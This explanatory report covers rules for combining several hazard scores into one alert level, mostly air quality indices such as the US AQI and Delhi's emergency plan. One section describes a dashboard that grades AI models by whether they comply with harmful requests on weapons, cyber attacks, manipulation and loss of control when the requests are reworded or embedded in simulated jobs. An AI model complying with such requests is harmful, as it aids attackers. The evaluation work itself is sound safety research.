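# Rules for combining several hazards into one alert level

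## What it means to combine several hazards into one alert level

Many public warning systems measure several hazards and publish one number, colour or level. Air quality reports work this way, as do many of the scoring schemes that organisations use to rank their risks. Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar problem because they test each model for dangerous abilities in several domains, such as biology and computer hacking. In every such system, someone has to choose a rule for combining the measurements into one result, and that rule determines which situations rank as worse than others.

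On a hazy day, a city's monitors return separate readings for ozone, fine particles, coarse particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, but the city has to publish one colour. US metropolitan areas with more than 350,000 people have a similar duty. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, they must report one Air Quality Index value and its category, such as "Moderate" or "Unhealthy", every day. Colour is optional, but areas that use it must keep to six set colours, which run from green to maroon. Suppose ozone is very high and the other five readings are low. More monitors would not settle whether the colour should match the ozone or be milder because the other readings are low, or whether a day with six middling readings is better or worse than this one.

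### The terms

A dimension is something the system measures, such as a pollutant, the likelihood of an event or an AI model's skill at hacking. Raw measurements of different dimensions rarely share a unit, so the system first converts each one to a common scale, say 0 to 10. The converted score is called a sub-index. A situation's profile is the list of all its sub-indices in a fixed order. A day with very high ozone and little else might have the profile (9, 1, 1, 1).

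The combining rule, which much of the literature calls an aggregation rule, is the function that takes a profile (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) and returns one number or level. The alert level is what the public sees, and it is one of a few ordered steps, each tied to some advice or action. Often the rule returns a number, such as 324, and a list of bands then converts that number into a level, such as "very poor".

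### Why publish one level, and what goes missing

One reason to combine hazards is that a list of raw concentrations means little to anyone who does not know the level at which each pollutant becomes dangerous. Carbon monoxide becomes a concern at several milligrams per cubic metre, while some toxic compounds become a concern at nanograms per cubic metre, a unit a million times smaller. In *Air Quality and Air Quality Indices*, a survey of five European indices, de Leeuw and Mol (2005) wrote that the strength of an index is its ability to translate complex air conditions into something simple and visual that relates to health. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave much the same reasons for the US index and added that a single index promotes uniform use across the country.

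The other reason is that a single level can trigger action by many bodies at once. In Delhi, the Commission for Air Quality Management, a government body, runs a four-stage emergency plan and ties each stage to a band of the city's air quality index. Gupta (2026), in *Delhi-NCR Air Quality Turns ‘Very Poor’ For First Time This Season*, gives the bands as 201 to 300 for Stage I, 301 to 400 for Stage II, 401 to 450 for Stage III, and above 450 for Stage IV. When the index reached 324 on 2 November 2026, the commission invoked Stage II without separate arguments about particles, ozone and nitrogen dioxide. Hindustan Times' *Delhi AQI turns very poor as CAQM invokes GRAP stage 2* lists staggered office hours for government employees and higher parking fees among the measures.

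Officials treat the index as the main input to their decision, though, and keep some discretion. Four days later the commission moved to Stage III, which banned non-essential construction and older petrol and diesel cars, even though Xinhua's *India imposes stricter pollution control in capital amid deteriorating air quality* (2026) gives that day's index as 382, short of the Stage III band. The commission was responding to a steady rise in the index and to weather that kept the pollution from dispersing. On 17 November it lifted Stage III with the index at 204 but kept Stage II in force, as ETV Bharat's *Delhi-NCR Pollution Curbs Eased As CAQM Revokes GRAP Stage III* (2026) describes, although 204 belongs to the Stage I band. Other bodies then act on the commission's decisions. Delhi's education department, for example, cited the end of Stage III when it told schools to bring all their pupils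 back to the classroom.

Combining several hazard scores into one alert level unavoidably loses some information. If a system scores four dimensions in whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible profiles. If six colours represent these profiles, each covers about 2,400 of them on average. The combining rule can only determine which profiles share a colour.

De Leeuw and Mol point out that different pollutants may determine an air quality index from one day to the next, so a given value does not correspond to a particular mix of pollutants or a particular effect on health. A reader who sees the same value on Tuesday and Wednesday cannot tell whether the air stayed the same or whether particles replaced ozone as the pollutant that set the index. All five indices in their survey published the highest sub-index, which also leaves out whether pollutants strengthen or weaken each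 other's harm. They looked briefly at an index that adds the pollutants together and found similar drawbacks, since its value is not directly related to the mix either.

A single index for a city also hides differences within it. On the morning of 18 November, Delhi's index stood at 214 while individual stations ranged from 113 to 399, according to Business Standard's *Delhi air pollution*. The choice of rule for combining stations is much the same as for combining pollutants. In the survey by de Leeuw and Mol, the French index took the highest sub-index at any station in the city, while the Belgian one averaged the concentrations over all stations first. One heavily polluted station could therefore set the level for a whole French city, whereas averaging would reduce its effect in a Belgian one.

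Publishers can report some of the information that the alert level leaves out. US rules require the reporting agency to name the "main" pollutant, the one with the highest index value. In this report, that pollutant is the driver, meaning the dimension (or dimensions) responsible for the level. Reporting index values for the other pollutants is optional. *A new roadmap towards improving air quality indexes* (2026), from the World Health Organization's European office, goes further and recommends publishing pollutant concentrations alongside the index. How much of this detail readers need depends on what they are deciding. The colour may be enough for someone deciding whether to go for a run, but an official choosing between stopping construction and stopping cars needs to know which pollutants are in the air.

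### Parallel hazards and joint factors

Two profiles with identical numbers can describe very different dangers, because dimensions can relate to harm in two ways.

Parallel hazards are hazards that can each cause harm without the others. For example, a car may have worn brakes and bald tyres. Either fault can cause a crash, and fixing the brakes doesn't make the tyres safer.

Joint factors are dimensions that together make up one risk. A gas leak causes an explosion only if there is a spark. Sunburn takes both strong sun and bare skin, so a person who stays covered up at noon does not burn. The pair that risk managers use most is likelihood and severity. An event that cannot happen poses no risk, however severe it would be. Likelihood and severity can, for instance, form the two sides of a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating for each combination.

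The test for telling parallel hazards from joint factors is whether any danger remains when one dimension is set to zero. Let H(s₁, …, sₙ) be the expected harm from a profile of scores. H stays above zero for parallel hazards when one score is high and the rest are zero, but for joint factors it is zero whenever any score is zero. The test only works if zero on the scale means absence. Many scales start at 1 or use words such as "low", and an event with a "low" likelihood can still happen.

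Air pollutants are, at least to a good approximation, parallel hazards by this test, because fine particles can still harm the lungs without ozone. *Statistical strategies for constructing health risk models with multiple pollutants* cites studies that link fine particles to ill health and others that implicate carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone. Their separate effects are harder to establish in practice, because people breathe all of these pollutants together and the traditional method estimates the effect of one at a time. The paper also describes a single pollutant as an inadequate proxy for the whole mixture.

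Parallel hazards can act at the same time. Worn brakes and bald tyres together are worse than either fault alone, and pollutants can add up in the same way. *A Multi-Pollutant Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) Based on Short-Term Respiratory Effects*, a study from Stockholm, found that the risk from combined exposure rose most between March and June, when coarse particles, ozone and birch pollen were all relatively high. Pollen and ozone are still parallel hazards on the definition above, since either can trouble a sensitive person when the other is absent. According to the study, it may also matter to people which of them is the cause. Publishers of air quality indexes treat such combinations differently. WHO's *Air quality indexes* (2026) distinguishes conventional indexes, which are based on the one pollutant that most exceeds its standard, from health-based ones, which represent the combined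 risk of several.

Some profiles contain both parallel hazards and joint factors. Suppose a Delhi forecaster scores the coming week on farm smoke, traffic exhaust and stillness of the air. Smoke and exhaust are parallel hazards because either can make the city's air harmful without the other. Stillness is a joint factor with both. ETV Bharat's account of the commission's order lists low wind speeds and weak vertical mixing among the conditions that stop pollutants from dispersing, but still air would harm nobody if the city had no emissions. The harm therefore requires smoke or exhaust, together with still air, and a bracketed list of three scores doesn't show that structure.

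### Four rules and three profiles

Most of the combining rules in use belong to one of four families.

The worst-hazard rule sets the level at the highest sub-index in the profile, max(s₁, …, sₙ). The US Air Quality Index is an example.

A weighted composite multiplies each sub-index by a weight and adds the results, w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. If the weights are equal and sum to one, this is the ordinary mean.

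The product rule multiplies the sub-indices, s₁ × … × sₙ, so a single zero makes the result zero. A common variant, the geometric mean, takes the nth root of the product, which returns the result to the original scale.

In a lookup table, such as a risk matrix, somebody writes down a level for each combination of scores instead of using a formula. Two dimensions with five steps each need only 25 entries, but the four dimensions counted earlier would need 14,641.

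Three invented profiles illustrate how far the rules can diverge. Each has four dimensions scored from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more on any dimension is unacceptable. Profile A is (9, 1, 1, 1), with one unacceptable score and three very low ones. Profile B is (5, 5, 5, 5), with middling scores and none unacceptable. Profile C is (9, 8, 8, 8), with unacceptable scores on every dimension. In this comparison, the equally weighted mean represents the weighted composites.

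| Profile | Unacceptable scores | Maximum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (9, 1, 1, 1) | 1 of 4 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| B = (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 of 4 | 5 | 5 | 625 |
| C = (9, 8, 8, 8) | 4 of 4 | 9 | 8.25 | 4,608 |

These figures can be compared only within a column. The product runs from 0 to 10,000, so profile A's product of 9 is near the bottom of its scale, while a 9 from the maximum rule is near the top of its own.

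Whether A or B is worse depends on the rule. A is worse by the maximum (9 against 5), but B is worse by the mean (5 against 3) and by the product, where its score is almost 70 times as high. Much of that factor arises because multiplying the scores stretches the scale. Taking the fourth root of each product narrows the gap to 5 against about 1.7, but B is still worse.

The rules also differ over A and C. The maximum is 9 for both, so a reader who sees only the result cannot tell one unacceptable score from four. The mean and the product put C far above A. The lookup table has no column because its makers choose its entries and could put A above B, below it, or level with it.

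All of this disagreement comes from the rules, since the scores never changed. Whether A is worse than B depends on what the four scores measure. If they measure four pollutants, people are breathing an unacceptable amount of one of them. If they measure four conditions that must all hold before an accident can happen, three of the four barely hold.

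## Scoring each hazard on a common scale

The comparison of profiles A, B and C took the scores as given. In a real system, designers have to choose how many points each concentration is worth. They also have to decide how to reduce many readings to one, since a city with a dozen monitors reporting hourly has nearly 300 ozone readings a day. These choices come before the combining rule and can change the alert level even when the rule stays the same.

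### From a concentration to a sub-index

The US Air Quality Index runs from 0 to 500. For each of its six pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has set breakpoints, concentrations that correspond to fixed values of the index. The table below gives the breakpoints in eCFR for 24-hour average concentrations of fine particles (PM2.5, meaning particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) and eight-hour average concentrations of ozone.

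| Category | Index | PM2.5 (µg/m³) | Ozone (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.0–9.0 | 0.000–0.054 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 | 0.055–0.070 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | 0.071–0.085 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 | 0.086–0.105 |
| Very Unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 | 0.106–0.200 |
| Hazardous | 301 and above | 225.5 and above | one-hour readings apply |

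Between two breakpoints the index follows a straight line:

I = (I₂ − I₁) / (C₂ − C₁) × (C − C₁) + I₁

Here C is the measured concentration, C₁ and C₂ are the breakpoints just below and just above it, and I₁ and I₂ are the index values at those breakpoints.

Suppose a city's highest 24-hour reading for fine particles is 43.27 µg/m³. The rules cut the figure to one decimal place without rounding, so C is 43.2. That lies between 35.5, where the index is 101, and 55.4, where it is 150.

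I = (150 − 101) / (55.4 − 35.5) × (43.2 − 35.5) + 101
I = 49 / 19.9 × 7.7 + 101
I = 119.96

The sub-index rounds to 120, which is in the "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups" band. If ozone on the same day is 0.077 ppm, the same formula gives 49 / 0.014 × 0.006 + 101 = 122. The city reports 122 and names ozone as the main pollutant, because the US index is the highest sub-index.

Outdated breakpoints are easy to use by mistake. In the regulation's own worked example, an eight-hour ozone reading of 0.130 ppm scores 206 because the calculation uses the older breakpoints of 0.116 and 0.374 ppm. With the current table, it scores 226. Both scores are "Very Unhealthy", so the mistake doesn't change the band here, but it could for a reading near the edge of one.

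An index point also represents different amounts of pollution at different levels of the scale. One point represents 0.18 µg/m³ of fine particles in the "Good" band, about 1.4 in the "Unhealthy" band, roughly eight times as much, and about 0.5 in the "Hazardous" band. A rise from 40 to 50 therefore means an increase of less than 2 µg/m³, while a rise from 160 to 170 means an increase of about 14. This is fine if the index is only used to rank days, but it is awkward for any rule that adds or averages sub-indices.

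### What makes a 120 equal to a 120

Drawing straight lines between the breakpoints is arithmetic, but choosing the breakpoints takes judgement, because the units don't determine which concentrations of two pollutants are equally bad. EPA scored both 55.4 µg/m³ of fine particles and 0.085 ppm of ozone at 150, so it treated them as equally bad for the purpose of a public warning.

The worst-hazard rule depends on the common scale because it compares the sub-indices directly. In the example above, ozone scored two points higher than the particles. If EPA had ended ozone's "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups" band at 0.090 ppm instead of 0.085, the same ozone reading would have scored 116, and the particles' score of 120 would have set the level. The colour would still have been orange, but the city would have named a different pollutant. It might also have warned different people, since the required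 list of sensitive groups depends on the pollutant.

According to eCFR, EPA usually sets the breakpoint for an index value of 100 at the pollutant's legal short-term limit, which applies to its average over a day or less. The breakpoint for 50 is the annual limit if there is one, and otherwise either half the short-term limit or the level where cautionary advice begins to make sense. For fine particles, the annual limit of 9 µg/m³ and the daily limit of 35 µg/m³ explain the first two steps in the table.

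A score of 100 for ozone and a score of 100 for particles both mark a legal limit that EPA set to protect health, so they are comparable in that respect. There is less reason to treat scores of 50 as equal, because the basis for that score varies by pollutant. For fine particles, it also involves comparing a single day's average with a limit meant for a whole year.

Above 100, the index values are defined even more loosely. The eCFR describes the higher categories as reflecting increasingly serious health effects in a growing share of the population, which leaves considerable room for choosing each breakpoint. In slides on its proposed revision, EPA (2023) explained that the old particle breakpoints at 200 and 300 dated from 1999. The agency had set them by drawing a straight line from the lower breakpoints to the value for 500. It proposed replacing them with values that took account of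 newer population studies and controlled experiments on people.

A revision to the EPA's Air Quality Index that took effect in 2024 lowered the PM2.5 concentrations assigned to several index values. *EPA Finalizes Revised PM2.5 Standard* (2024), a notice from AIHA, an association for workplace health professionals, reports that the concentration for an index of 200 fell from 150 to 125 µg/m³. The concentration for an index of 300 fell from 250 to about 225 µg/m³, and the concentration for an index of 500 fell from 500 to about 325 µg/m³.

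A particle concentration of 140 µg/m³ has a sub-index of about 195 ("Unhealthy") on the old breakpoints and 215 ("Very Unhealthy") on the new ones. If ozone had a sub-index of 200 on a day with that concentration, the driver would be ozone under the old table and particles under the new one.

ORCAA's *EPA Updates Particulate Pollution standards*, a notice from a regional air agency in Washington State, told residents to expect such shifts when wildfire smoke arrives. It also said that "Moderate" now begins at 9 µg/m³ instead of 12. Anyone comparing counts of "Unhealthy" days from before and after the 2024 change therefore has to recalculate the earlier years first, or the change in the scale will look like a change in air quality.

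The ozone bands have also changed. When the legal limit changed in 2008, EPA (2008) moved the top of the "Moderate" band to 0.075 ppm and adjusted the other bands in proportion. The top of that band is now 0.070 ppm, so a reading of 0.073 ppm, which was "Moderate" under the 2008 table, now scores 108.

The 2024 particle breakpoints are still in the regulation as of June 2026, but the annual limit behind one of them, 9 µg/m³, is in dispute. Twenty-five Republican-led states and several business groups sued to overturn the limit, and EPA, under a new administration, then asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own rule. The court refused, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). It also held that EPA may tighten a limit between scheduled reviews without a "thorough review" of the science, as Harvard Environmental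 & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* explains.

Industry groups are still contesting that point and petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 August 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). If they win and the limit returns to 12, EPA will lose its stated reason for setting an index of 50 at 9.0. The upper breakpoints would be less vulnerable because they are based on health studies rather than the annual limit.

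### Many readings of one hazard

A pollutant's sub-index is calculated from a single concentration, so the many readings from a city's monitors must first be reduced to one figure. For fine particles, the US procedure averages each monitor's readings over 24 hours, takes the highest average in the area, converts it to a sub-index and then compares that with the sub-indices for other pollutants. So although the US index counts as a worst-hazard index, it also uses averaging.

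EPA bases an area's air quality index on the highest monitor rather than an average, according to its data Q&A page *Why do you use the highest summary statistic (AQI/concentration) among all monitors*. The legal limits aim to have every monitor in an area meet the standard individually, and the index follows the same principle. An average could be under the limit even when one neighbourhood was over it.

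This argument rests on consistency with the law, but a typical resident may breathe much cleaner air than the worst monitor records. The spread between Delhi's stations showed how wide the gap can be. The US rules allow, but do not require, agencies to publish separate values for parts of a metropolitan area.

Using the highest monitor reading also makes a city's result depend on how many monitors it has. Adding a monitor can raise the city's reading on a given day but can never lower it, so if two cities are equally polluted, the one with more monitors will tend to report a higher reading.

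A sub-index for a single pollutant can also draw on more than one averaging period. Areas normally base the ozone sub-index on eight-hour averages, but in a few places one-hour readings give an earlier warning, and agencies there may calculate both sub-indices and use the higher. Sulphur dioxide has one-hour breakpoints for the lower part of the scale and 24-hour breakpoints from an index of about 200 upwards. In both cases, the agency applies a combining rule to a single pollutant before it combines pollutants, and readers of the index don't see that step.

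An agency that averages its monitors must also decide whether to average before or after converting concentrations to sub-indices. Suppose one monitor reads 9.0 µg/m³ and another reads 125.4. Their sub-indices are 50 and 200, which average 125, or "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups". The concentrations average 67.2 µg/m³, which converts to 159, or "Unhealthy". The results differ because the line relating concentration to index changes slope at each breakpoint. An agency that uses the highest monitor avoids this problem, since the monitor with the highest concentration also has the highest sub-index.

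### Averaging first or taking the worst first

When a procedure uses both an average and a maximum, their order affects the result. The next table gives invented fine-particle readings, in µg/m³, from two monitors for each eight-hour period of one day.

| | Night | Daytime | Evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North monitor | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| South monitor | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Higher of the two | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

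The US procedure averages each monitor's readings over the day and then takes the higher average, which is 50. Taking the higher reading in each period and then averaging would give 70. On the US scale, 50 converts to 137 ("Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups") and 70 converts to 161 ("Unhealthy").

The average of the maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages, because it can use readings from different monitors in different periods, while the maximum of the averages uses one monitor's readings for the whole day. The two figures are equal only if one monitor is highest, or tied for highest, in every period.

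The two averages also measure different things. A person who spent the whole day beside the south monitor breathed air that averaged 50. Only someone who followed the pollution across the city would have breathed an average of 70. But the higher figure measures how bad the worst spot in the city was at a typical moment, which may be more useful to an official deciding whether to send out inspectors.

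The order can change which of two cities looks worse. If a second city has one monitor that reads a steady 60 and another that reads a steady 10, both methods give it 60. That is worse than the first city when each monitor's readings are averaged first (60 against 50), but better when the worst reading in each hour is taken first (60 against 70).

### Test items in place of monitors

People who test AI models face the same choice, but they use test questions instead of monitors. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades AI models. It covers four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.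 The team tested 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks.

Each model receives every item in several versions. Some reword the request, make it more or less formal, or frame it differently, for example by asking for a list of steps. Another asks the model, after it answers, whether it is sure. A longer version places the request in a simulated job, with instructions, background documents and some pressure to complete the task. The model also receives the item as published, but that answer doesn't count towards the grade because the published text may have been in its training data.

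Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are safer, the reverse of the pollution scale. The average view includes all the altered versions. The worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item, then averages those scores across items, following the same order of steps that gave 70 in the pollution example.

The switch to the worst case lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. It also reversed some close pairs:

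| Model | Developer | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.70 | 65.35 |
| GPT-oss-120b | OpenAI | 83.52 | 65.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 72.35 | 50.28 |

The reversal between the two OpenAI models is slight. They differ by 0.18 points on average and 0.59 in the worst case, and chance alone could probably move a score based on 1,188 items by about a point. The other pair is more informative, because the two models have almost the same average but differ by more than 14 points in the worst case.

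Suppose a safety test has 100 items, each worded five ways. One model fails all five wordings of 20 items and passes everything else. Another fails one wording of every item. Both average 80%. If each item is instead scored by its worst result, the first model still scores 80%, but the second scores 0%.

Only five of the 153 pairs among the 18 models switched order in the ranking, but the scores themselves changed far more. Because the dashboard converts scores to grades using fixed bands from F− to A+, the choice of view can lower a model's grade by several steps even if its rank stays the same.

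The order of steps accounts for much of the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79.29 on the reworded items and 88.10 on the simulated jobs. If the index had averaged each stage first and then kept the lower average, the model's worst-case score would have been 79.29, almost 14 points above the published 65.35.

A good reason to score each item by its worst answer is that a person who is refused help with an attack can rephrase the request, so one bad answer in five may be enough. But a minimum is sensitive to mistakes in the test. A blind human rater compared 96 rewritten items with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% did for manipulation. A version that changed the meaning of a request can set the whole item's score, whereas an average would dilute its effect. As with monitors, adding versions can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged.

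The worst-case view applies only within individual items, not across the four risks. In one view of the dashboard, Anthropic's models score 85.7 on weapons, 73.3 on cyber attacks, 75.4 on loss of control and 59.8 on manipulation. Their overall score is 73.5, the plain average of the four, which earns a B+. A worst-hazard rule would have given 59.8, which the dashboard grades as C+.

That comparison assumes that a point means the same in all four columns. The pollutant scales can be aligned by their legal limits, but the Systemic Risk Index has no equivalent. A low manipulation score could mean that the models behave worse in that area or that its benchmarks are harder to pass.

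The index also measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, not how capable it is, so a weak model that always complies gets a poor grade even if its instructions would never work. Users can include capability with a slider, which combines the safety score s with a general capability score c from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The combined score is a weighted geometric mean, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is the slider's setting. At w = 0, only the safety score counts. At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 drops to about 63. Because c measures general ability, even the combined score does not show whether a model could help build a weapon.

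Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements about it on a five-point scale. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score means, 17 for telling whether the dashboard was showing the average or the worst case, and 14 for understanding how that choice affects the rankings. Only 10 reported understanding what the score does not represent. The sample was small and recruited by convenience, and the questionnaire measured only how well people thought they understood, so the number who actually did could well be lower.

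## Tests that a combining rule should pass

Once the hazards are on a common scale, one way to choose a rule for combining them is to write down in advance what any acceptable rule must do, and then try each candidate on profiles likely to expose its faults. The literature on environmental indices and on measurement contains four such tests, which concern order, eclipsing, ambiguity and relabelling.

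The profiles are again A = (9, 1, 1, 1), B = (5, 5, 5, 5) and C = (9, 8, 8, 8). Scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more is unacceptable.

### Order

Let f be the combining rule, and let x and y be two profiles where each score in y is at least as high as the matching score in x. The weak form of the order test requires f(y) ≥ f(x), so raising any score never lowers the result. A rule that passes this form is called order-preserving. The strict form requires f(y) > f(x) whenever at least one score in y is higher, so raising any score always raises the result.

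C has the same first score as A and higher scores on the other three dimensions. The maximum is 9 for both, so it passes the weak form and fails the strict one. The mean and the product are higher for C, so they pass the strict form here. The product fails the strict form when a score is zero, because (0, 5, 5, 5) and (0, 9, 9, 9) both give zero. The order test can't rank A against B, because A is higher on one dimension and B is higher on three.

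Failing the weak form is a serious fault, because dirtier air could then bring a milder warning. Designers can introduce this fault by accident if they average only the hazards that are present, since (9, 0, 0, 0) then scores 9 but (9, 1, 0, 0) scores 5.

A more plausible rule can fail in the same way. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes a revised air quality index that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2004. The ordinary index is the maximum of the sub-indices, so it gives 100 to both (100, 100, 100, 100, 100) and (10, 10, 10, 10, 100), although the air is surely much better in the second case. The revision therefore multiplies the maximum by two factors, one based on the average of the sub-indices and the other on their Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the values are equal.

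Suppose a rule multiplied the maximum by the entropy alone. The profile (100, 50, 50, 50, 50) has an entropy of about 1.561, so it would score 156.1. If a second pollutant then doubled to 100, the entropy would drop to about 1.550 and the score to 155.0. Multiplying by the average as well would fix this case, because the average rises from 60 to 70.

The strict form has a different problem, because a published level can never satisfy it when there are only a few levels. Suppose there are four dimensions, each scored from 1 to 4. Going from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4, 4) by raising one score one step at a time takes 12 rises, three for each dimension. This gives a chain of 13 profiles, each worse than the one before. No chain can be longer, because every rise adds at least 1 to the total score, which only runs from 4 to 16.

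The strict form would need 13 different levels for this chain. With four levels, at least four of the 13 profiles must share one, since three profiles per level would account for only 12. An order-preserving level can change at most three times along the chain, so at least nine of the 12 rises leave it unchanged.

With n dimensions of k steps each, a chain can contain n(k − 1) + 1 profiles. Four dimensions scored from 0 to 10 allow a chain of 41, and a six-colour scale would miss at least 35 of the 40 rises.

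The combining rule determines where these ties occur. If the first dimension rises to 4 before any other moves, the maximum reaches the top level after three rises and stays there for the other nine. A designer could instead add the scores and divide the totals into the bands 4–7, 8–10, 11–13 and 14–16, which would spread the changes of level almost evenly. The strict form is still a reasonable requirement for the number behind the level, if the publisher also reports that number.

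### Eclipsing and ambiguity

The terms eclipsing and ambiguity go back to *Environmental indices* (1978), in which Wayne Ott compared the air and water pollution indices of the time. D'Costa (2008) quotes his definitions in *Development of Source and Treated Water Quality Indicators For Drinking Water*. Eclipsing occurs when the overall index does not reflect an extremely poor value for at least one pollutant. Ambiguity occurs when the overall result is poor but no sub-index is poor.

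Let u be the score at which a single hazard becomes unacceptable, and let U be the combined result at which the level becomes unacceptable. A rule eclipses a hazard if some profile includes a score of u or more but gives a result below U. The rule is ambiguous if some profile has every score below u but gives a result of U or more.

With both limits at 8, the mean eclipses the first hazard in profile A, because that hazard scores 9 but the mean is only 3. Even if one hazard is at 10, the top of the scale, the other three must average more than 7.3 for the mean to reach 8. The problem grows with the number of hazards. One hazard at 9 and nine at 1 give a mean of 1.8.

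If U is 8, the sum never eclipses a hazard, because a single score of 8 reaches the limit. But the sum for profile B is 20, far above the limit, although none of its hazards is unacceptable. Eight hazards that each scored 1 would also reach the limit. *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices* describes a related fault called rigidity, in which adding variables makes an index artificially worse.

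Pindex, an early air pollution index that Roberts and colleagues trace to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1960s, had this weakness. It divided the amount of each pollutant by the level known or thought to be harmful, then added the results. One pollutant at 100% of its harmful level therefore counted the same as five pollutants each at 20% of theirs.

No choice of the limit U lets the sum avoid both eclipsing and ambiguity. To avoid eclipsing, (8, 0, 0, 0) must be rated unacceptable, so U can be at most 8. To avoid ambiguity, (7, 7, 7, 7) must be rated acceptable, so U must be above 28. The mean fails for the same reason, since its limit would have to be at most 2 and also above 7.

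A rule avoids both faults only if its result is unacceptable exactly when at least one hazard is. The worst-hazard rule always meets this condition. If designers apply both tests at every boundary between levels, the published level must always match the level of the highest sub-index, so the worst-hazard rule is the only choice.

A rule has more freedom when it only has to work at a single boundary. One option is to raise each score to a power p, add the results and take the pth root, which D'Costa says reduces both faults. With whole-number scores and p = 11, (8, 0, 0, 0) gives 8 and (7, 7, 7, 7) gives about 7.94, just under the limit. This rule also gives C about 9.5 and A about 9.0, whereas the maximum gives them the same score.

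These two tests suit parallel hazards. For joint factors, a low result despite one high score may be right, as with a severe event that almost never happens. The ambiguity test also assumes that a hazard below its own limit is acceptable whatever else is present. This is doubtful for some pollutants, since Roberts and colleagues note that sulphur dioxide does more harm when particles are in the air. If the four hazards in B strengthen one another in this way, an alarm for B might be correct, and designing the index to prevent it would be a mistake.

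### Relabelling

Many scores are only ranks. An expert who rates a hazard 9 may mean that it is worse than an 8 and better than a 10, without any view on how much. Any other numbers in the same order would then express the same judgment, so a ranking of profiles shouldn't depend on which numbers the designer picked.

A rule passes the relabelling test if it ranks any two profiles the same way, ties included, after their scores are renumbered. The renumbering can be any that always gives a higher score a higher new number, but it must be the same for every hazard.

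Renaming 9 as 30 and 10 as 31, with the other numbers unchanged, turns profile A into (30, 1, 1, 1) and raises its mean from 3 to 8.25. B still has a mean of 5, so A now ranks above B even though the hazards have not changed. The maximum is now 30 for A, 5 for B and 30 for C, which gives the same ranking as before. The product still ranks B above A, by 625 to 30, but renaming 9 as 700 would reverse them.

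The maximum passes this test for every renumbering φ. Because φ keeps the scores in order, the highest score in a profile is still the highest after renumbering, so max(φ(s₁), …, φ(sₙ)) = φ(max(s₁, …, sₙ)). If one profile had a higher maximum than another, it still does, and equal maxima stay equal.

The rule with the eleventh power fails. It gives (8, 8, 8, 8) about 9.07, slightly more than A's 9.0, but the order reverses when 9 is changed to 30. So a rule can pass the strict order test and avoid both eclipsing and ambiguity at the limit, yet still depend on arbitrary numbers.

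The maximum is not the only rule that passes the relabelling test, either. A designer could rank profiles by their highest score, break ties by the second-highest, and so on. C would then rank above A, because its second-highest score is 8 and A's is 1. This method only compares scores, so no renumbering changes the ranking. It also passes the other three tests, including the strict form of order. Converting the ranking into a few published levels creates ties again.

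### Scales and comparable dimensions

Whether relabelling is a fair test depends on how much information the scores carry. Measurement theory classifies scales by which changes to the scores preserve that information.

On an ordinal scale, such as the ranking of minerals by hardness, any change that keeps the order is permissible. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the permissible changes replace x with ax + b, where a is positive, so both the unit and the zero point can change. A ratio scale, such as mass or length, has a natural zero, so only the unit can change, which replaces x with ax.

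Roberts and colleagues define a statement as meaningful if no permissible change of scale alters whether it is true. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" is not meaningful by this definition, because it is true for 80°F and 40°F but false for the same temperatures in Celsius, 26.67 and 4.44, which have a ratio of six. A meaningful statement can still be false, such as a person's claim to weigh a thousand times as much as last year, which is false in every unit.

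By this definition, comparing means is meaningful on interval and ratio scales but not on ordinal ones. Comparing medians is meaningful on all three, but a median is a poor warning because two of five hazards could be at 10 without changing it.

A profile contains several scales. If changing one scale requires making the same change to the others, the dimensions are comparable, which means their scales line up in a way the designer can't alter.

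Sometimes the relative effects of different hazards are known scientifically. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives the example of nutrient pollution in soil and water, where a kiloton of phosphorus has about the same effect as ten kilotons of nitrogen. An index can count both in phosphorus equivalents, and if someone switches to pounds, they can adjust the weights to match.

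A combining rule can add hazards in a shared unit and still misjudge their relative harm. An early index added up the mass of each pollutant, which made carbon monoxide more than half of all emitted air pollution. Roberts and colleagues report that its share fell to just over 2% when Pindex weighted each pollutant by its harmfulness. The sum of masses was meaningful in the technical sense that changing the unit would not have altered the comparison, but it treated a gram of carbon monoxide as equal to a gram of nitrogen dioxide, which is far more harmful.

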